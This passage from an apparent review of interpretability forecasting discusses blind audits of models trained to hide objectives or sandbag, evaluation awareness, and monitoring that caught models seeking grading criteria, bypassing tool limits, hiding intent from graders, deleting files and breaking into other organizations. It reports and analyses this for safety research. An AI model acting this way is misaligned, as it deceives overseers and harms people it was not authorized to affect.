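| Unscoreable | Checkers who haven't seen the answers find that over 5% of the translations changed the meaning. The pair stays in the published record |
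| Date and test | A public registry supplies the date, and another team runs the test afterwards |

The registration pairs languages with equally little text online, because everyone already expects models to do worse in such languages. If the gap appears, the analyst adds 0.04 to her Brier total and the colleague adds 0.49. If it doesn't, she adds 0.64 and he adds 0.09. The gap appearing would also give a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, in her favour. This is modest evidence from one pair, so the registration covers 30 pairs.

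The 15-point rule is strict, so a measured gap of 13 points doesn't meet it. With 400 requests per language, the standard error of the gap is up to about 3.5 points, and a true gap of exactly 15 would be measured as less than 15 about half the time. She should allow for this when choosing her probability.

### Twelve forecasts of steering accuracy

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why a miss needs to be defined. Nadaf registered forecasts about function vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that make the model perform a task, such as giving a word's plural. Nadaf computed each vector by contrasting prompts that contain worked examples of the task with prompts that don't, the same method used to compute a refusal direction. Adding some multiple of the vector to the activations on a new prompt often makes the model do the task without examples.

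Nadaf tried this on 12 tasks, with eight wordings of each, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Before running any model, he recorded a predicted accuracy range for each task. The observed figures are averages over the six models.

| Task | Registered range | Observed | Nadaf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 | Falsified |
| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 | Partly confirmed |
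| Broader category of a word | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 | Partly confirmed |
| Capital of a country | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 | Partly confirmed |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 | Falsified |
| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 | Partly confirmed |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 | Falsified |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 | Falsified |
| Capital letters | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 | Falsified |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 | Falsified |
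| Reversed word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 | Partly confirmed |
| Reversed sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 | Partly confirmed |

Nadaf counts six predictions as falsified and six as partly confirmed. But all 12 observed figures lie above their predicted ranges, so on a strict reading every prediction failed. The result for reversed sentiment was more than twice the top of its range. The reported accuracies are the best over all layers and at least eight steering strengths, which may partly explain why the ranges were too low.

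The predicted order was more accurate than the predicted levels. Ranking the tasks by the midpoints of their predicted ranges gives a correlation of about 0.74 with the observed ranking, but Nadaf didn't register an order, so this comparison is post hoc. He also found that a model's accuracy without examples or steering correlated with its steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, so a forecaster could probably have ranked the tasks about as well just by running the models.

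After these misses, Nadaf kept the task categories and introduced a threshold of 0.10, below which he counts steering as failed. He says the failed predictions led him to add it. The threshold is reasonable, but he chose it after seeing the accuracies, and the paper's main finding depends on it.

That finding compares steering with the logit lens, a tool that applies the model's output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words score highest. Nadaf sorted 72 combinations of task and model by whether each method scored above 0.10. Only steering passed in ten combinations, and only the lens passed in three. He defines successful steering by average accuracy over the eight wordings, but his counts appear to use the best wording. On the broader-category task, one Llama model averaged 0.085 but counts as a success because its best wording reached 0.40. Applying the stated rule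 to the averages in the paper's tables changes the counts from ten and three to nine and eight. The imbalance therefore depends on whether steering is judged by its average or best wording, which the registration didn't specify.

The registration didn't cover the paper's main hypothesis either. According to the abstract, Nadaf expected the lens to fail wherever steering failed, but later in the paper he writes that he had predicted the lens would find the answer where steering failed. Readers can't tell which he believed before the experiment. He deserves credit for publishing a poor record, but it doesn't support the claim that he can predict what function vectors will do.

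### Forecasting a new model from old conversations

OpenAI registered forecasts of actual misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, but made them without interpretability. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, fabricated facts and lying about the use of tools. Some graders read the model's written reasoning, but none used its activations. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast for its rate after release.

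Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two baselines. For the first, they assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second, which covered nine categories, used "Challenging Prompts", an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the test result to the logarithm of the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit the line's two parameters, so this baseline was bound to be unreliable.

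They scored each forecast *p* against *K* cases of misbehaviour in *N* real replies:

loss = −(1/*N*) [*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)].

As with the Brier score, a lower loss is better, and a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating. For GPT-5.4, *N* was about 700,000. The team registered hypotheses that its forecasts would have a lower average loss than each baseline. It also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

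The forecasts went through three versions. In the table, a negative difference means that the simulation beat the baseline.

| Version | Difference from previous rates | Difference from Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026 | +0.000048 (p = 0.64) | −0.000058 (p = 0.13) |
| Amended on 20 April, outcomes unseen | −0.000078 (p = 0.20) | −0.000092 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | +0.000032 (p = 0.66) | −0.000061 (p = 0.047) |

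The p-values come from a test that reverses the signs of the category differences in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and in the final version 24 of them were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result, so p = 24/512.

The March forecasts have the best claim to be prospective predictions, and they didn't clearly beat either baseline. Their registration date is slightly puzzling. Williams and colleagues say they registered the forecasts before release, but they also say the measurement window opened seven days after deployment. The window opened on 12 March, which puts the release on 5 March. Whether they registered before or after the release, they did so before any of the replies they later measured existed.

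By 20 April GPT-5.4 was public and the measurement window had closed. Williams and colleagues had made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts without changing the categories, hypotheses or scoring rule. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. If so, they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results, and as evidence about the method the new forecasts deserve nearly as much weight as the earlier ones. But readers now have to take the team's word for this, because the company already held the data. What the team heard about GPT-5.4 during weeks of public use could also have influenced its changes to the simulation. The new forecasts get no credit as a warning, because they came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

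After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors. Correcting one made the Challenging Prompts baseline stronger. The other was in the registration, which listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The true rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the wrong figure had made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. After the corrections, the team's method no longer had an apparent advantage over that baseline. Both corrections went against the team's method, which makes them easier to believe. But people who know the results can't be sure they looked equally hard for errors that favored their method and errors that hurt it, and Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory.

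Williams and colleagues had also registered average loss as their score, and on that measure the simulation did worse than using the previous rate as the forecast. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but a few big errors largely account for its higher average loss. One was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

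The team also reports that the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. These cases cover three releases, two of which the team analysed retrospectively, and include only rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody can apply that filter before knowing the outcome. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

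The prediction of no new misbehaviour held, assuming the audit would have found any that occurred at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

An interpretability researcher who wants to forecast a new model's failure rates should register her forecasts and compare their accuracy with that of two baselines, this kind of simulation and the previous model's rates. Even the simulation couldn't beat the previous model's rates on average.

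### Forecasts of what the tools would achieve

Researchers can also register forecasts about interpretability research itself. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a critic of how companies present such research, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He gave a 99% chance that people would look at what activates a feature and judge whether it made sense. Other predictions concerned practical results, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour competitively with other methods.

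Casper (2024) graded the paper in *EIS XIII* on 21 May, the day it appeared. He judged that it had achieved the first three items, the only ones he had thought more likely than not, and none of the other seven.

He also scored the paper against his expectations. For each item, the paper received 1 − *p* points if it achieved the item and −*p* if it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given. The total was −0.74 because he had expected 3.74 achievements on average and counted three. A shortfall of less than one could easily be chance. The total also doesn't measure his accuracy. Someone who had given all ten items a probability of 0.374 would have got the same total without distinguishing the likely items from the unlikely ones.

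Casper graded his own forecasts, and some of their wording left room for judgement. A commenter on *EIS XIII* asked whether the paper's examples of steering a model with features counted as a practical task. Casper agreed that they were good experiments, which was why he had accepted the third item. But he didn't think they showed competitiveness, because the researchers hadn't compared steering with any other way of changing a model.

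Someone later turned the list into a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The question allowed a further year and accepted results on any model about as capable as the one in the paper, and it resolved to "no". Neither record concerns a model's safety failures, but Casper attached a number and a date to a doubt that critics usually express only in general terms.

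### Safeguards from other sciences

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. A researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and tests it blind on models she hasn't studied. She then changes the mechanism in graded amounts and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly, controlling for other explanations. Finally, she tests whether the claim holds in a new setting without readjusting the method.

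Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified 92% of the positive cases. The interventions had the predicted effect in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds and rejected 13, which shows that the procedure can produce negative results. Applying it to a safety failure would be harder, because there are rarely 300 comparable language models to test.

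In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar results from AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In their own example, they gave a language model random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable.

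The simplest remedy Méloux and colleagues suggest is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and shrank other effects considerably. They also point to psychology, which responded to its own false results with pre-registration, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests.

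They call the comparison with a random network a very low bar. In their view, the deeper problem is the one that appeared in the toy networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where incompatible explanations fitted equally well. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different values of its parameters always imply different observations:

*θ* ≠ *θ′* implies P*θ* ≠ P*θ′*.

If two accounts of refusal imply the same compliance rates in every language tested, a researcher has to register a prediction about a case where the accounts differ, because correcting for multiple tests cannot distinguish them.

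*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that each was partly right but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose shared guidelines and cite two precedents, the reporting rules for gene-activity experiments in biology and a system for grading evidence in medicine. They also want a public platform for failed replications and negative results. This would help with selective reporting across teams, which a single team's registration can't prevent.

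### Objections to registration

Registering a prediction doesn't make a weak theory stronger. Nadaf's ranges came from expectations about which tasks were hard, not from an account of how function vectors work, so even correct ranges wouldn't have supported any particular mechanism. This is a reason for an entry to say how the prediction follows from the mechanism and what rival accounts imply. Registration may still help a theory develop, because a researcher who has to write down a number may discover that her theory doesn't give one. Three of the most useful results in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, including its main hypothesis, came from failures that the fixed thresholds had made too clear to explain away.

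Researchers can also game registration by making many predictions. Someone who registers 20, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one success. If she reports all 20, readers can bring that chance back to about 5% by requiring each prediction to meet a threshold it has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. Readers can't make this correction if she keeps 20 separate private files and publishes only the successful one, so an outside registry gives better protection than a hash on her own computer. She could instead register 20 predictions that everybody expects to come true, but comparing them with a baseline forecast would show that she had no skill.

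The most practical worry is that registration slows exploration, since researchers often don't know what is worth measuring inside a model until they have looked. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field should start out free and flexible, but they think this one is now ready for minimal standards that can change with experience. Registration also doesn't have to cover everything. *From Plato to Aristotle* separates predictions frozen before scoring from exploratory analyses and from claims formulated after the results were seen. An analyst can explore one group of models for months and register only the claim that she then tests on another group.

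Rigid registration can still have drawbacks. If Williams and colleagues had refused to amend their forecasts, they would have had to evaluate a simulation they already knew how to improve. By publishing the scores for both versions, they let readers see what the original forecasts achieved and how much the later changes helped. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". A reader who saw only the word "preregistered" could easily have missed that the best result came from the April forecasts and that the corrections weakened it.

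## Audits of planted flaws and of models about to be released

In a blind audit, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, has to find it. Researchers call models with planted flaws "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. In an early version of this test from 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted triggers (patterns in a picture that cause a particular wrong answer) in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find them.

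### Human auditors

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective.

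*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that features from a sparse autoencoder helped auditors identify the objective, but these features were only one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that uses no activations. It makes the model write the user's next message, which can reveal information the model has learned to withhold in its own replies. The audit therefore shows that people with a range of methods can find a concealed objective, but doesn't isolate what the features contributed. The auditors also had no harmless models to assess, so there was no penalty for being too suspicious.

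Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) penalized false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that these models had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

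The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from flipping a coin for each model.

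The probes did better than transcript reading on one sandbagger, correctly indicating deception across many tests. But they raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors found it hard to judge how far to trust the probes. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most effective method. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although it sometimes improved harmless models too.

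After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and new probes, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods. The game also included only five models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate any method's error rate reliably.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

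Human audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a bias against regulating AI. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

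The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. They ran 16 audits for every combination of target model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools used no activations. For each, another model wrote a wide variety of prompts, and the target then had to continue raw text (58.0%), write a user's message (53.2%) or finish an answer whose opening words were already fixed (51.6%). These tools did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

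The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table gives the average effect of five tools compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
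| Conversations demonstrating it | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The interpretability tools helped most on the models that were already the easiest to audit. One of these was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to government and regulation. But it did better with many varied prompts and no activations, finding the bias in 15 of 16 audits. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find this, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another by making the model write users' messages.

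Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide relevant evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

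Tests that score a tool's output directly can give a more favourable picture than audits. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), activation oracles did at least as well as the best method that didn't use activations on two of three tests of extracting a secret. In *AuditBench*, they were among the two strongest interpretability tools, but the auditing agent did better with varied prompts than with them. Tools are also improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed audit-style tests of whether a tool can reveal knowledge that a model hasn't stated, show that a hint misled it, or detect when it makes something up without saying so. Letting the tool read several layers and positions was among the changes that improved its results on these tests, but training it for longer sometimes made them worse.

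*AuditBench* compares interpretability tools with a rival method, which Sharkey and colleagues found missing from much of the field. On its evidence, an auditor who can add only one tool should choose a better way of prompting. This may change with a more capable auditor, since many of the failures occurred after the tool had produced a useful clue. The result is also an average, so a developer with time for several tools might reasonably include one that occasionally finds what the others miss.

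### How the planting affects the audit

Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from activation-reading tools in tests of ordinary behaviour. They attribute the same tools' earlier success on planted flaws to narrow training, which often leaves a concept active in a model even when the conversation is unrelated to it. In a popular test, researchers train a model to keep a word secret. An auditor can look at the activations just before the model replies and pick out any concept that doesn't appear in the prompt. This doesn't work when an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, causes the behaviour, because the relevant concept is already in the prompt.

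Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven different methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that the models showed their quirks about equally often. Otherwise a tool might have found one quirk more easily just because the model displayed it more.

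The researchers then applied four interpretability tools to 61 models. Success varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the type of model, and no training method consistently made quirks easiest to find. But the quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's ordinary training than when they had added it in a separate final stage. It was usually much harder to find in models that had acquired it by training on another model's responses. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but left them out of the main results because they gave too little valid signal.

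An audit's success rate therefore depends on how the flaws were planted as well as on the tool. Ordinary safety failures come from gaps in broad training, not from a concentrated dataset about one quirk, so the models with mixed-in quirks are probably the closer comparison. If so, the usual audits are too easy. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their own game may be too hard, because the red team trained the models specifically to fool the auditors, and flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. Since nobody knows which audits resemble the failures that matter, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

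### What finding a planted flaw is worth

A blind auditor can't start with a known failure and search for an internal pattern to explain it, which is what many of the language studies did. Her success is therefore better evidence for a method than a post hoc explanation would be. But she is detecting a flaw rather than predicting one, because it is already in the model and the people who planted it know what it is.

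The auditor also knows that there is something to find. Every *AuditBench* model had a planted behaviour, and two of the five models in the sandbagging game were sandbagging. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool raises an alarm on 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If half the models in an audit are flawed, 90% of the alarms are correct. If only one model in a hundred is flawed, about 8% of the alarms are correct. A developer who wants to use the tool before a release needs to know its false-alarm rate on models without planted flaws and to estimate how common the flaw is.

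A small change would let an audit include a real prediction. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each behaviour by running the target model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit it. Before seeing the responses, one auditor could use the model's activations to forecast which scenarios would elicit the behaviour. Another auditor, with only chat access, could make the same forecasts, and the researchers could compare their Brier scores. This would test whether looking inside the model helps auditors predict where a flaw will appear once they know it exists.

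### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Developers also audit models whose flaws nobody planted. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. Some cards now include interpretability findings. Readers can judge these much like forecasts, by checking whether they predicted a future failure, whether the transcripts already showed the problem, and whether later events matched the findings.

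Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes an investigation of evaluation awareness, or signs that a model recognizes it is being tested. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers then suppressed directions in the model's activations that were associated with tests or fake content. The model mentioned testing less often, and for some directions it began to misbehave, in up to 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features as a control produced no misbehaviour. However, the misbehaviour rate didn't exceed the roughly 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4 without any intervention, and in a separate test about financial crimes, the model never misbehaved, even with the directions suppressed.

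The finding was evidence that good behaviour in tests might not carry over fully to ordinary use, but it didn't include an expected rate of misbehaviour there. The transcripts were already reason for the same concern, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. The activations provided further evidence that recognizing a test affected the model's behaviour. In one case, suppressing a direction in the activations changed the behaviour even though the original answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that someone reading only the answers would miss some of the effect.

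Anthropic also checked whether the features could predict behaviour without any intervention. It had an earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompt alone, before the model answered. So although suppressing the features clearly changed the model's behaviour, they poorly predicted when it would misbehave.

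Later cards partly support the warning. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Evaluation awareness has persisted, but these reports don't show the large gap in behaviour between tests and real use that would make it dangerous. Neither card establishes how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in real use. For that, Anthropic would have had to forecast a rate of misconduct and compare it with the rate in real conversations.

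### Monitoring a model during training

In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes using sparse-autoencoder features to monitor training. The researchers listed concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and identified matching features. They later added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. During training they regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. An automated system removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deceit, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

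In one flagged episode, the model searched its files for information about how its work would be scored while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it got around the limits on its tools while features for "security bypass" and stealthy investigation were active. The researchers used these activations to find the episodes among a great many transcripts, but anyone who read the transcripts of these episodes could have seen what the model did.

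This is a useful form of detection, but its value depends on how well the features pick out serious episodes, because a threshold set at the top 1% will always flag something. A fair comparison would give another model the same amount of compute to read transcripts, then count the serious episodes among, say, the first 200 that each method flagged. Anthropic presents its episodes as case studies, which can't show how the two methods compare.

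Anthropic came closer to naming a future failure in a third episode. The model was supposed to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for doing so. It emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic warned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as morally significant could in principle encourage misbehaviour elsewhere, but gave no probability and didn't say what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Anthropic also sensibly corrected some of the training problems it found this way, but correcting a problem removes the chance to see whether a warning about it was right. Researchers could test the warning safely by recording what they expect to differ between two copies of a small model, then training one copy with such episodes and the other without.

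### Explaining reckless actions

The same card examines cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview took drastic steps to complete a task, such as deleting files without permission or searching for login credentials they hadn't been given. Anthropic already knew about these actions from transcripts, so it was explaining them after the fact. Features related to risk or rule-breaking were often active during the actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had some awareness that they were unsafe or against the rules.

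When the researchers strengthened directions associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Strengthening directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In transcripts without any intervention, the directions for positive emotions were also more active, on average, just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think. Few people would have guessed this from reading the transcripts, and Anthropic calls it somewhat unexpected. Researchers could base a forecast on this result by using the activity of these directions to rank new situations by risk, then comparing that ranking with one from a model that read only the transcripts.

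Such a forecast couldn't rely on the names of features, because a more active "unsafe" feature didn't always mean more danger. In the missing-credentials case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" greatly reduced the search for credentials because the model refused to go on. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but because the model didn't consider the risky step at all. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged misbehaviour and a larger one prevented it. Anthropic also found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a forecast based on an early version might fail for the released model.

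Activations may be most useful where the transcript leaves something out. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside analysis of the card, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but didn't write this in its scratchpad. If this reading of the activations was correct, a person checking the written reasoning would have missed the intention. Tools that turn activations into sentences can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept when it appears repeatedly at different points in the text.

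Karvonen and colleagues observe in a blog post that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Without one, readers generally can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the activations and how much was already visible in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues suggest marking the two kinds of evidence separately. They also point out that researchers often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

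Karvonen and colleagues also criticize claims that seem to be only about a model's state. Anthropic reported, for example, that Mythos Preview represented one attempt to get around a permission check as legitimate. This reassures readers only if they infer that the model wouldn't have made the attempt if it had represented the action as wrong. That inference is about a different situation, and Karvonen and colleagues think activation readings alone are only suggestive evidence for it. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but admit that a clean test is often hard to design.

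### The agent incidents of July and August 2026

In July and August 2026, AI developers disclosed unauthorized behaviour by their agents, including break-ins at other organizations during evaluations. Anthropic had reported related behaviour in April in the card for Mythos Preview, which said that the model had evaded restrictions, searched for credentials and looked for the criteria for grading it. Published interpretability work had therefore already described, in a broad sense, agents that exceed their authority to complete a task.

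Anthropic was describing things its model had already done, and the transcripts showed them, so this hardly counts as a prediction of the break-ins. Someone could have forecast from the transcripts alone, without seeing any activations, that capable agents would continue to overstep their limits. The card for Mythos 5 reported in June that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The card also included an interpretability finding that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, which describes the model's state but does not predict where it would act this way next.

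None of these findings is a forecast of how often a named model would leave its test environment. System cards are only part of the published research, so such a forecast may exist elsewhere. Developers may also have had internal warnings that they never published.
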